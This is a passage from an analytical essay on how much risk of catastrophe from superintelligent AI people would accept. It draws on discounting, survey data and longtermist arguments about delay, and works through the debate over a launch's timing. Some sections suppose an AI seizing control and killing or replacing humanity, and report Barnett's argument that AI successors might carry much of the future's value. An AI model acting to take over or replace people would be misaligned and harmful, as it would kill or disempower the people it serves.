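Lashkari's estimates of 0.3 to 0.8 look doubtful by this test. A person with a γ of 0.5 would accept a 50% chance of dying immediately if surviving meant 16 times their present consumption. For someone who now consumes $40,000 a year, that is $640,000 a year. It is hard to believe that most people would accept this gamble. Low values of γ may describe how people respond to modest changes in income and still be badly wrong about large gambles, including one on the riches AI might bring.

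This limit applies only to money. Someone who would refuse a 10% risk of death for a billion dollars may accept the same risk for an operation that would double the time they have left.

### From one patient to everyone

A seriously ill patient has less to lose than a healthy person. If all years of life count equally, someone with two years to live should accept up to a 90% risk of death for a chance to gain another 18, while a healthy person with 40 years left should accept at most 31% for the same gain. Bostrom argues that everyone is in the patient's position, since everyone will eventually die, but the comparison holds only if AI could extend life by centuries. If it would add only a decade or two, a dying patient's choices are a poor guide to what a healthy person should accept.

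Patients usually have better information too. A heart surgeon can tell them how earlier operations turned out. No such record exists for superintelligence, so people who dislike unknown odds would want a larger benefit to take the chance.

Patients can also decide differently from one another. A person should accept a 20% risk in exchange for 1,400 years of life no better than today's if they discount the future at less than about 9.6% a year. In the 2004 military survey, a little over half of enlisted personnel seem to have discounted future money at less than that. If the offer were an operation, those people could have it and the rest could decline. With AI, everyone faces the same risk, so nearly half of the enlisted personnel would run a risk they would refuse. Military staff don't represent the public, and their views about money may not match their views about life, but people differ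 so much in every study of this kind that any single level of risk will be too high for many of them.

The medical studies cannot show how much less risk people would accept if a failure also killed their families and ended humanity.

### Whether the danger itself makes people impatient

All the estimates so far treat impatience as a fixed trait, but the risk of extinction may affect it. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner consider people who face a yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes and a yearly chance M of human extinction. A person who cares only about their own consumption should give next year a weight of (1 − m) × (1 − M), because it makes no difference to them whether they die alone or with everyone else.

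If the population is stable, a person who values their descendants' consumption as much as their own should give next year a weight of 1 − M, where M is the probability of extinction. Ordinary deaths don't lower this weight because new births make up for them, but births can't make up for extinction. In genetic terms, children are only a partial replacement, since each inherits about half of a parent's genes, so ordinary mortality still causes some impatience.

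The model also implies, awkwardly, that someone who saw their descendants as a complete replacement for themselves would gain nothing from living 1,400 years instead of 40. They would therefore accept no risk for longer life alone.

If people come to believe that extinction is more likely, they should put less weight on the future, whether or not the belief is accurate. Growiec and Prettner argue that this reduces people's incentive to invest in preventing extinction, and that the response should be at least as strong as a person's response to learning that they have a terminal illness. The economists offer this weaker incentive as one explanation for why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

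In the formula for acceptable risk, a continuing danger of extinction adds to the discount rate. The one-off risk at launch should not be added, because it is already the risk being chosen. Suppose people discount at 3% and also face a 1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics. If superintelligence did nothing about those dangers, the risk they would accept for 1,400 years of ordinary life would fall from 44% to 37%. If it removed them, the acceptable risk would rise to 53%. Other extinction risks can therefore make people more or less willing to gamble on AI, depending on whether superintelligence would remove them.

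The argument about prevention is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for people who believe that a measure such as a pause or safety research will lower the risk, but this is the normal case, because few people would pay for a measure they expected to fail. With a 3% discount rate and 40 years left to live, permanently removing a 1% yearly risk of extinction would add about 18% to the value of a person's life. Removing a 5% yearly risk would add 91%, even though the greater danger had made the person more impatient. The paradox does apply to measures that lower the risk only briefly. Lowering it by one percentage point for a single year is worth about 40% less to someone who expects a 5% risk every year than to someone who expects 1%, because the first person expects a shorter future.

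## How much people care about strangers and future generations

Most of the calculations so far assume that people care only about their own remaining years. But people also care about their families, to some extent about strangers, and perhaps about whether humanity carries on after them. Caring about others who are alive now mostly doesn't reduce the risk a person would accept on everyone's behalf, but caring about future generations does.

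### Giving to people near and far

The usual way to measure generosity comes from the psychologists Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*. A participant imagines a list of the 100 people closest to them, with their dearest friend or relative at number 1 and a mere acquaintance at number 100. They then choose between $75 for, say, the tenth person and a smaller or larger sum for themselves. The sum at which they switch falls with distance along a hyperbola,

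v = 75/(1 + k × N),

where N is the other person's place on the list and k measures how quickly generosity fades. With a typical k of 0.05, people would give up about $71 for the closest person, $50 for the tenth and $12.50 for the hundredth. The money is usually imaginary, but students who knew that the experimenters would really post a money order for one of their choices gave up almost as much.

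Taken literally, this curve implies that the 100 people on the list together matter about 35 times as much to the participant as the participant does, but people don't behave that way. Americans give about 2% of GDP to charity, and well under a tenth of that goes abroad. The governments of rich countries spent about 0.3% of national income on foreign aid in 2024, less than half the United Nations' longstanding 0.7% target. People are evidently more generous with a windfall, when asked about one friend at a time, than with their salaries and taxes.

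The curve may not describe most of humanity either. *Generalizability is not optional* (Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 43 groups of participants from earlier studies and found that 40 consisted of Americans, university students or both. The researchers then ran a version of the task with real payouts, worth up to about a day's wage, among 200 villagers in Bangladesh, 44 in Indonesia and 40 American undergraduates. The Americans gave less to people they were less close to. In Bangladesh and Indonesia, closeness made no difference once the researchers controlled for need and kinship, but people gave less to those better off than themselves.

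Age is also related to how quickly generosity falls with social distance, but studies have found opposite patterns. In *Age Differences in Social Discounting and Charitable Giving in a US Sample*, Lu and Löckenhoff (2023) tested 426 Americans aged 18 to 96 and found that generosity fell faster among older people. Earlier, smaller studies, mostly in Asia, had found the reverse.

People also treat harm differently from money. *Social discounting of pain* reports several experiments in which participants chose to endure pain themselves to spare an anonymous stranger, and paid more to relieve the stranger's pain than their own. A gamble on AI could kill other people, so experiments about sharing $75 may understate how much people would care about the risk to others.

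### Why concern for living strangers cancels out

None of this disagreement about generosity has much effect on the acceptable risk. Let W be how much a person cares about everyone else now alive, all together, compared with themselves. If everyone faces the same gamble, with the same life at stake and the same life to gain, refusing it is worth (1 + W) × V₀ and going ahead is worth (1 − p) × (1 + W) × V₁. The factor 1 + W appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the old formula,

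p* = 1 − V₀/V₁.

Someone who gives 2% of their income to others might have a W of around 0.02. Someone who cared about each of eight billion strangers a millionth as much as themselves would have a W of 8,000. If they discounted the future at 3% a year, both would accept a 44% risk of catastrophe for 1,400 years of life no better than today's, because the strangers who might die are the same people who might live that long.

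Altruism makes it worth spending more to lower the risk, but it doesn't change the highest risk worth accepting. The person with a W of 8,000 should be willing to spend far more of their own money on safety research, since each percentage point of risk they remove protects many people they care about.

The cancellation depends on everyone sharing equally in the gains. Someone who would die in a catastrophe but gain nothing from success stays at V₀ whether the gamble succeeds or is never taken, so concern for them counts only against the gamble. If half of a person's total concern were for people like that, the risk they would accept would fall from 44% to 28%. Villagers with no access to new medicines, or people whose governments keep them from the benefits, might be in this position for decades.

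It also fails if people care more about not harming a stranger than about doing the stranger an equal amount of good, as the experiments with pain suggest. If someone weighs the harm twice as heavily as the good, the risk worth accepting on strangers' behalf again falls from 44% to 28%. Many people would reject any such trade made without the stranger's consent.

### Children and parents

Family ties are less one-sided, since concern for parents favours developing AI sooner and concern for children favours delay. Bostrom thinks friendship doesn't clearly favour either, because very old people have outlived many of their friends and very young people have not yet made many. He finds one slight reason for delay. If society gives extra weight to the old because they have less time left, it should also give extra weight to the people they love, who are mostly younger.

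A person who would accept the 44% risk for themselves should accept only 31% on behalf of a child with 70 years left, who has more to lose, and 76% on behalf of a parent with ten years left. Someone who cared equally about themselves, one such child and one such parent would accept 50%, slightly more than for themselves alone. If they cared only a quarter as much about the parent as about the child, they would accept 42%.

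People probably favour the young. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) asked Americans in the early 1990s to choose between two medical programmes of equal cost, one to cure diseases that kill younger adults and the other to cure diseases that kill 60-year-olds. The median respondent treated saving either one 20-year-old or one 40-year-old as equivalent to saving about seven 60-year-olds, although a 20-year-old has only about three times as many years left as a 60-year-old, and a 40-year-old about twice as many. Four in ten respondents preferred to save 200 people aged 20 rather than 6,000 people aged 60.

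These answers did not depend on the respondent's own age, so older people also favoured the young. That counts against Bostrom's argument for hurrying for the sake of the old. The public seems closer to the "full cup" view, which he rejects, that living much past 70 adds little. But Cropper and her colleagues asked about ordinary old age, and people might give more weight to a 60-year-old who could expect centuries of good health.

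### Adding the continuation of humanity

People who have not yet been born would lose everything in a catastrophe, but most of them would have lived whether or not anyone built transformative AI. The continuation value (F) accounts for concern for them, and it can include more than their happiness. Growiec and Prettner also mention the loss of human history and heritage, which would matter even to someone who didn't care about unborn strangers.

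Without transformative AI, a person has their own life, V₀, and the continuation of humanity, F. If they go ahead, they have a probability 1 − p of getting V₁ and F, and otherwise they lose both. Going ahead is better as long as (1 − p) × (V₁ + F) exceeds V₀ + F. Setting V₀ to 1 and rearranging gives

acceptable risk = (V₁ − 1)/(V₁ + F).

The numerator is what success adds, and the denominator is everything lost in a failure. With a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years of life are worth 1.79 times as much as the 40 years people have now, so V₁ is 1.79. The table applies the formula to this case and two others, one where life after success is also twice as good and one where people don't discount the future.

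| F | 3% discount rate, same quality of life | 3% discount rate, life twice as good | No discounting, same quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 72% | 97% |
| 1 | 28% | 56% | 94% |
| 10 | 7% | 19% | 76% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 25% |

In the first case, a person would need an F of 77 to refuse any risk above 1%. A longtermist's F would be far larger than any in the table.

Two complications raise the acceptable risk again. One is concern for other living people, which makes no difference when F is zero but otherwise reduces the effect of F. If W is how much a person cares about everyone else alive relative to themselves, F/(1 + W) replaces F in the formula. When W is 9, an F of 10 has the same effect as an F of 1 would without concern for others, and the acceptable risk is 28% instead of 7%. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how much a person values humanity's future relative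 to all the living people they care about, including themselves.

AI might improve the future as well as the present, but the formula assumes that later generations do equally well with or without it. If F is 1 without AI and success would double it, the acceptable risk rises from 28% to 47%. This strengthens the case for going ahead only if the alternative is never building AI. If people could build it later and more safely, future generations would get the same improvement after a short delay.

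### Lives now and lives later

Cropper and her colleagues come closest to measuring how quickly concern fades with time. They surveyed more than 3,000 households by telephone and asked respondents to imagine that pollution would kill some people this year and others in the future. The government could afford only one of two programmes, one saving 100 lives now and the other saving, for example, 200 lives in 25 years. A second question made the rejected programme more attractive. The researchers varied the numbers across respondents to estimate when the median person would switch.

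| Years until the later lives are saved | Later lives equal to one life now | Implied yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 17% |
| 10 | 3 | 11% |
| 25 | 6 | 7% |
| 50 | 11 | 5% |
| 100 | 44 | 4% |

Most of the fall comes early. After the first 25 years, the number of later lives needed to match one life now grows by only about 2.6% a year. Respondents also varied widely around the median. When the delay was 100 years, 47% preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 later. At every delay, about one in ten chose the later programme even when it would save fewer people than the one today.

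Some respondents who always chose to save lives in the present had reasons that have little to do with caring less about future people. In the Washington survey, which used delays of 25 to 100 years, 31% of these respondents expected better technology to save future lives anyway, and 15% said the future was uncertain. Another 32% thought people should live day by day, and only 7% mentioned that they or their families might be among those saved. Later technology couldn't make up for extinction, so the table probably overstates how steeply people would discount that loss.

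Parents with children under 18 at home had discount rates about 1.5 percentage points higher than other respondents for delays of 25 years or more, so they gave less weight to the distant future. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children during childhood and expect them to look after themselves later.

The medians allow a rough estimate of F if we assume that births continue at today's rate of about 16 a year for every 1,000 people alive, and that a person values the birth of a new human being as much as saving an existing one, which many people would think too generous. Weighted by the answers in the table, all future births would then equal about a quarter of the number of people alive now. A newborn has more years ahead than the average living person, which raises F to about 0.3, measured against everyone alive. In the 3% case, the acceptable risk would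 be 38%, not far below the 44% for someone who places no value on the future.

This estimate has a serious gap because the survey only concerned people who would exist anyway and whose deaths the government could prevent. Someone who cares little whether 200 strangers die of pollution in 2090 may still care a great deal whether anyone is alive then. To measure that concern, researchers have to ask about extinction directly.

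### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, since only the third ends human history, but he expected most people to disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction by surveying 2,507 people drawn from the British public, the American public and Oxford University students. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst were then asked which of the two differences was greater. In the basic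 version, 83% of the British sample and 88% of the American sample ranked the outcomes this way.

Other participants saw four altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people and go on to a long future, but could not recover from extinction. The last described that future as free of war, crime and sadness. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one.

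| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and his colleagues also put the question to 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version, and 95% did when told the future would be very good. Members of the public came close to those figures only when the future was described as a utopia.

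The answers to Parfit's question also put a bound on F. If the lives of everyone now alive are together worth 1, a catastrophe that kills 80% of them is a loss of 0.8. Killing the remaining 20% as well adds a loss of 0.2 plus F. This second loss is larger than the first only for someone whose F is above 0.6, which in the 3% case corresponds to an acceptable risk of 33%. Without a prompt, about four in five people in the two general samples gave answers that imply an F below 0.6. After a few sentences about the long term, the British sample was split almost evenly, so its median F was close to 0.6.

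That bound is loose in several ways. A respondent who imagined starving survivors would judge an 80% loss worse than the number of deaths suggests, and one who doubted that humanity would recover from such a loss would see part of the future as already lost. Both would seem to have a lower F than they do. A question with two answers also cannot show whether F is 1 or 100. The reminder was hardly neutral, since it explained in bold type which consequences participants should consider.

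Still, the results give little support to the idea that people feel strongly about future generations whenever they think of extinction. The sterility version is especially informative because nobody is killed in it, but humanity still ends. More than half of the British participants who answered, and 71% of the Americans, still saw a greater difference between nobody and 80% of people becoming sterile than between 80% and everyone. They seem to have been thinking mainly about the people who would suffer.

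These may not be people's considered views. Schubert and colleagues found that participants in both countries who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. In a blog post about the work, also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) describes lay opinion as relatively unstable, partly because most people have hardly thought about the subject. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. Participants also rated how important it was to prevent extinction compared with spending on education, health care and social security, and the average was 5.4 on a seven-point scale from much less to much more important. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse.

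Because of that last pattern, someone who believes AI will deliver its promised benefits will probably come to care more about humanity surviving to enjoy them, so optimism about AI can raise both V₁ and F.

### What people do for the future

Some defenders of rapid AI development prefer to judge people by their behaviour. If ordinary people cared deeply about later generations, the argument goes, they would save much of their income for them, voters would not tolerate large public debts that their descendants must repay, and birth rates would not be falling across the world. Parents make sacrifices for their children, but few people make any for strangers who might live in 2200.

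This evidence fits a low F, but it is weaker than it looks, because people are choosing how much to give to future generations, or how many descendants to have themselves, on the assumption that humanity will go on regardless. One family's savings do nothing to prevent extinction, so a person could value humanity's survival greatly and still see no point in saving for it. Descendants may also be much richer than we are, so leaving them a debt doesn't show indifference to whether they exist. A couple who decide against a third child can reasonably expect other people to have children. Governments do sometimes plan for the distant future, for example by storing nuclear waste so that it stays contained for centuries.

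A better test would be a choice in which humanity's survival was at stake and everyone had to contribute. With a value of a statistical life of $10 million, a person who cared only about themselves should be willing to pay $10 to lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. With an F of 10 they should be willing to pay $110, and with an F of 100 about $1,010. If all 340 million Americans had an F of 100, they should support spending more than $340 billion on that tiny reduction. Voters seem very unlikely to agree to this, which is some reason to think few of them have an F that high.

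However, public spending isn't conclusive evidence of how much people care about strangers and future generations. As with asteroid defence, low spending may reflect how governments handle remote dangers more than what their citizens value.

The answers people give without much thought fit an F of around 0.3 to 0.6, which implies an acceptable risk of 33% to 38% in the 3% case. Reflection seems to raise F, but nobody has measured by how much. If F settled at 10, the same person would accept a risk of only 7%, even though they had learned nothing new about AI.

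## Longtermist thresholds and the price of a year's delay

Longtermists have an enormous continuation value (F), so they should refuse almost any risk if the alternative is a safe world that never gets transformative AI. But longtermists mostly argue about when to build it, because they want the distant future to have its benefits too. That choice depends on the price of delay, which is the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, that makes a year's delay worthwhile. People with a lower price will wait longer.

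### Ten million years for one percentage point

The best-known longtermist estimate of the loss from delay is more than twenty years older than Bostrom's timing paper. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, there would be 10^23 people at a time, and every second's delay in settling those stars would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^38 potential lives per century of delay.

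Bostrom argues against haste despite these figures, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Suppose the future lasts T years, all equally good. A one-year delay loses 1/T of its value, and one percentage point of extinction risk loses 1/100 of it. The two losses are equal when the delay lasts T/100 years, which is ten million years if T is a billion.

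Delay costs something only if AI would have gone well. If the probability of catastrophe is p, then

price of delay = (1 − p)/T.

The number of future people doesn't appear in this formula because it multiplies both losses equally. But with 10^23 future people, those alive today hardly affect the total, even though AI might save many of the roughly 60 million who die each year.

The result also requires that later years count as much as earlier ones. Bostrom says the loss from delay would remain enormous with some discounting, but discounting changes the tradeoff between delay and risk much more. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, a one-year delay loses 0.1% of the future's value however large the future is, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to ten years instead of ten million. At 3%, it justifies about four months.

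### When a longtermist should stop waiting

Bostrom sums up his advice to utilitarians as "Minimize existential risk!", but a longtermist should still eventually accept some risk from AI rather than wait until it is perfectly safe. If the future lasts a billion years, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than one ten-millionth of a percentage point. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. After about 170 years, another year's work would lower the risk by less than that threshold, and a longtermist should go ahead. If no amount of work could get the risk below 5%, they should wait about as long and then accept the 5%.

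A permanent ban wouldn't satisfy longtermists either. Bostrom defines existential risk as the risk of extinction or of anything else that permanently and drastically limits what intelligent life from Earth could become. By that definition, giving up advanced AI forever would be an existential catastrophe if humanity could never settle other star systems without it.

Even 170 years is too long if other dangers threaten humanity in the meantime. Binder's model of AGI deployment allows for them. Suppose they have a probability μ of ending humanity each year until a successful launch of superintelligence removes them. Humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then

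e^(−μt) × (1 − p),

where t is the length of the wait and p is the AI risk when it ends. Waiting another year reduces this chance by a fraction μ. It also raises the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, by some fraction. Waiting should end when that fraction has fallen to μ. The price of delay is therefore μ × (1 − p), or roughly the background danger itself when the AI risk is small.

If humanity faces a constant background risk of extinction, μ, each year, and safety work cuts the AI risk, p, by a fraction r each year, the best time to launch is when p has fallen to μ/(μ + r). In Binder's example, μ is 0.1% and r is 10%, so the risk at launch is about 1%. If p starts at 20%, humanity would wait about 30 years. Any launch with some chance of success is better than never launching, because waiting forever means certain extinction.

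Binder worries about leaders who care more about their own survival, or their country's, than about humanity's. A government that saw a 1% chance of being destroyed each year would launch AI at a risk of about 9%. Publishing a new safety technique could therefore backfire if it made AI safe enough for that government to launch but still too dangerous for humanity. In Binder's model, however, the government would launch anyway once the risk fell to 9%, so the technique would mostly bring the launch forward. It would raise the total risk only if the government would otherwise never have launched, or if someone more careful would have launched first.

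### The price for people alive now

The same equation works for someone who cares only about people alive today, with the ordinary death rate replacing the danger of extinction. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. If AI would end those deaths, a year's delay breaks even when it cuts the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, the break-even reduction falls to 0.63 points, because one launch in ten would have saved nobody. If AI would prevent only half of those deaths, the break-even reduction would be about half as large.

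Bostrom had already noticed this difference in 2003. He wrote that a utilitarian who counts only existing people should put more emphasis on speed, because people alive now must survive long enough to benefit from humanity's eventual settlement of space. The 2026 timing paper calculates how long they should be willing to wait.

As in Bostrom's timing model, impatience can raise or lower the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay. Suppose a person discounts the future at 3% a year, faces a 10% risk from AI and expects 1,400 years of life if AI goes well. The required reduction falls to about 0.3 percentage points if those years would be no better than life today, and rises to about 1.8 points if they would be twice as good. Concern for humanity's future lowers it again. With no improvement in quality of life, it is about 0.04 points for someone who values humanity's continuation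 ten times as much as the rest of their own life.

### Guesses about common sense

Nobody has surveyed the public about how to weigh a year's delay in transformative AI against the risk of catastrophe, but participants on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI safety, have offered guesses. Their main exchange was in 2025, in the comments on *Winning the power to lose*, an essay Grace first posted in November 2024.

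A participant who opposed long pauses thought that, by common sense, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by closer to 1 percentage point than 0.1 to be worthwhile. Societies spend vastly more on health care and medical research than on preventing extinction, which suggested to this participant that they care mainly about keeping living people alive. The participant also cited public debt, low savings and falling birth rates as evidence.

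A longtermist participant guessed 0.1. The participant thought people care more about their children growing up, and about humanity lasting at least several more generations, than about defeating ageing, and don't regard death after a long and healthy life as very bad. The participant started from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, and halved it because people care more strongly about children.

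The opponent of long pauses answered that much medical research targets the diseases of old age, even if nobody calls it anti-ageing research, and that most people would eagerly buy a treatment that worked. The longtermist partly agreed but still thought people would give a child or young adult five to ten times as much weight as someone who could live to 130. Cropper and her colleagues' survey supports that guess, as it found a seven-to-one preference for saving 20-year-olds over 60-year-olds. If ordinary deaths counted for a seventh as much as deaths in a catastrophe, the price of a year's delay would fall from 0.7 to 0.1. That adjustment is a little too large, since many people who die each year are young.

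A third participant thought even 0.1% was far too high for society as a whole. They argued that no government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AGI a year earlier, and that society would probably endorse a level closer to 0.01%. The longtermist replied that governments don't yet take AGI seriously, and that they already tolerate large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce with some sacrifice. People may also object to adding 0.1 percentage points of risk by speeding up, yet see no need to remove the same amount by slowing down.

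The longtermist's price was also 0.1, but for a different reason. They imagined a United States already working hard to make AI safe, and thought each year of waiting carried about a 1% chance of a shock, such as a war, that might leave someone less careful in charge. If such a shock raised the risk from AI by ten percentage points, a year's delay would add 0.1 points of risk on average. When they ignored such shocks and counted only the people who would die during the delay, their price was 0.002. Even that is 20,000 times the price implied by *Astronomical Waste*, partly because they gave some weight to ordinary moral intuitions.

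The table collects these figures. Its last two columns assume that the risk starts at 20% and that safety work cuts it by 10% a year.

| View | Main reason | Price of delay (points) | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, higher guess | Societies spend heavily on keeping living people alive | 1 | 10% | 7 years |
| Every death counts equally | 0.7% of people die each year | 0.7 | 7% | 10 years |
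| Common sense, lower guess | Children matter more than ending old age | 0.1 | 1% | 30 years |
| Longtermist, with other dangers | Shocks could make AI development less careful | 0.1 | 1% | 30 years |
| Society's endorsed level | No government would knowingly take a larger risk | 0.01 | 0.1% | 53 years |
| Longtermist, without other dangers | Future people, plus some weight on common sense | 0.002 | 0.02% | 69 years |
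| *Astronomical Waste* | A future lasting a billion years | 0.0000001 | 0.000001% | 168 years |

Because the risk falls by a constant percentage each year, a price ten times lower adds only 23 years to the wait. If the risk fell by 50% a year, it would add less than five. Values make the most difference when safety progress is slow. If the risk started at 20% and safety work cut it by only 1% a year, someone with a price of 0.7 would launch immediately, while someone with a price of 0.1 would wait 69 years.

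Much of the disagreement on the forum was about how much a delay would reduce the risk. The longtermist expected a well-timed five-year pause to halve it. Starting from 20%, that is an average reduction of two percentage points a year, enough to justify the delay on every estimate in the table. The opponent of long pauses doubted that any delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount.

In a separate discussion, another participant objected that a price of 1 point would be ruinous over time, since accepting a 1% chance of extinction every year to get AI sooner would leave only a 37% chance of surviving a century. But the price applies to the timing of a single launch. A person with a price of 1 point would accept an extra 30 points of risk only to avoid a 30-year delay, and would have no reason to accept that risk if ten years' work could remove most of the danger.

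### If waiting achieved nothing

If delay doesn't make AI safer, the decision depends on how much risk is acceptable rather than on what each year of delay gives up. The longtermist participant guessed that someone with a common-sense view focused on people alive now would delay AI indefinitely once expected deaths reached somewhere between 5% and 20% of the population. They added that typical people are quite averse to risk, so the real threshold could be much lower.

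The expected share of people killed equals the probability of catastrophe only if a catastrophe kills everyone. The participant thought AI could seize control and leave many people alive. If half of all people survived a takeover, expected deaths of 5% to 20% would correspond to a 10% to 40% chance of AI taking over.

For a catastrophe that kills everyone, the guessed limit is well below the 33% to 38% that people's unreflective answers about extinction seem to imply. A person who discounts at 3% and expects 1,400 years of ordinary life would set their limit at 20% if their F were about 2, and at 5% if it were about 14. Such a person would care far more about humanity's survival than the survey respondents seemed to. They might also expect much smaller benefits from AI, or dislike large gambles more than the formula allows.

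Another participant argued that a pause would be worthwhile even if it only postponed disaster, because if AI is going to kill everyone in ten years, a five-year pause gives people 50% more time. This argument holds if disaster is certain, but a pause also postpones any cures AI might bring. If the risk is below a person's limit and waiting won't reduce it, the case for a pause depends on whether they value the extra years of safety more than getting those cures sooner.

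### Would AI successors count?

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) disputes that an AI catastrophe would destroy the future. An asteroid that wiped out complex life might prevent civilisation from ever arising on Earth again, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and could settle the stars themselves. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be terrible for the eight billion people alive today, but the 10^23 future lives could still exist in another form.

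Opponents of delay sometimes add that every generation of humans is eventually replaced by another, and that preferring human successors to artificial ones is a kind of prejudice in favour of our own species. If artificial successors' lives were as valuable as human ones, a longtermist would see little loss in the replacement. The main harm of a catastrophe would then be the deaths of people alive today, and preventing ordinary deaths would be one of the main benefits of developing AI sooner.

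Counting the value of AI successors would greatly change the risk a longtermist should accept to avoid a year's delay only if those successors were worth almost exactly as much as human ones. In an earlier forum discussion, a longtermist guessed that an AI takeover would preserve 10% to 30% of the future's value. At 30%, a catastrophe would still destroy 70% of that value, and the acceptable risk implied by *Astronomical Waste* would rise by a factor of only 1.4. For the acceptable risk to reach 0.1 of a percentage point, the expected loss from replacing humanity would have to be about a millionth of the future's value.

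Defenders of AI successors reply that nobody knows whether their civilisation would be better or worse than ours, so longtermists should suspend judgement. But that uncertainty doesn't make the expected loss zero. People can try to pass on what they value, and those efforts would have failed with an AI that killed everyone. Such an AI might care about something as pointless as maximising a defunct company's profits. It might also lack consciousness, in which case its civilisation could contain no well-being. Barnett thinks this last worry is confused because he sees no reason why only biological brains could produce moral value.

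Barnett's argument mostly matters to people who judge the future impartially. Someone who fears for their own life and their children's lives would lose just as much even if the AI that killed them went on to build a flourishing civilisation.

### Can anyone predict the far future?

Barnett's other main objection is that nobody can know how today's choices will affect the world millions of years from now. Researchers disagree about the effects of housing policy over twenty or thirty years, despite plenty of data. Few people would support a devastating war because somebody calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years. Barnett thinks supporters of delay would have to show that it puts civilisation on a permanently better course, rather than postponing an inevitable handover to AI.

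Extinction is an unusually predictable long-run effect because it is permanent. A reader of the essay also pointed out that some broad outcomes are easier to predict than details. Someone who saw early humans appear five million years ago could not have predicted modern Africa, but might have guessed that humans would become dominant and chimpanzee numbers would fall. This answers the general objection that long-run effects are unpredictable, but supporters of delay still need evidence that it would make extinction less likely rather than just change when it happens.

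Barnett doubts that delaying AI would make it safer. He argues that aircraft, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer mainly because people used them widely, discovered the problems and fixed them, and he believes AI will too. Another reader replied that this is a reason to avoid speeding AI up, since society has less time to adapt when technology changes quickly. The comparison also fails for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it.

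Barnett would delay AI by a year to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he wouldn't delay it by a decade to lower the risk by one point. The reduction he would require for each year of delay is therefore between 0.1 and 10 points, which is compatible with counting every death equally. He says a decade's delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths that AI could have prevented, but at present death rates, about 620 million people would die in a decade from all causes.

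In forum comments, Barnett admits that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. But he says he would reject the longtermist argument even if the risk were higher, because giving full weight to 10^23 possible people makes everyone alive today count for almost nothing. Longtermists can avoid this by giving future people less than full weight, as the participant with a price of 0.002 did.

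### Mistakes in the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists greatly overestimate the value of reducing existential risk, even if future lives count equally and more good lives are better.

The mistake with the largest effect is to treat the whole future as if it depended on one danger. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom calculated that if the next billion years could hold 10^16 lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. But to last a billion years, humanity must survive ten million centuries in a row, and even a one-in-100-million chance of that requires keeping the risk below about two in a million per century. Thorstad notes that many longtermists put the current risk at 15% to 20% per century, roughly 100,000 times higher.

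He also shows that reducing one risk is worth less when others remain. In a well-known estimate, spending $250 billion to lower the risk from biological catastrophes by 1% would cost as little as 13 cents per year of life saved. If humanity faces a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the same programme costs at least $50 per year of life. If it lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost is at least $250. Ordinary health programmes in poor countries can save a year of life for about $100.

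Thorstad's remaining objection is that longtermists assume the population will stay large, although standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below a billion. A smaller population would reduce the value of preventing extinction, but it would also reduce the loss from waiting in the same proportion. It would therefore hardly change how much a year's delay must lower extinction risk for longtermists to accept it.

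Background risk has a far larger effect on how much a year's delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile. If humanity faces a constant 20% risk per century, it can expect to last about 500 more years, and the required reduction rises from a ten-millionth of a percentage point to about 0.2 points. Estimates like that 20% usually include the risk from AI itself, which the calculation should leave out. Toby Ord's estimate of about 17% for the next century includes 10 points for AI. The rest amounts to about 0.07% a year, so the required reduction is about 0.07 points.

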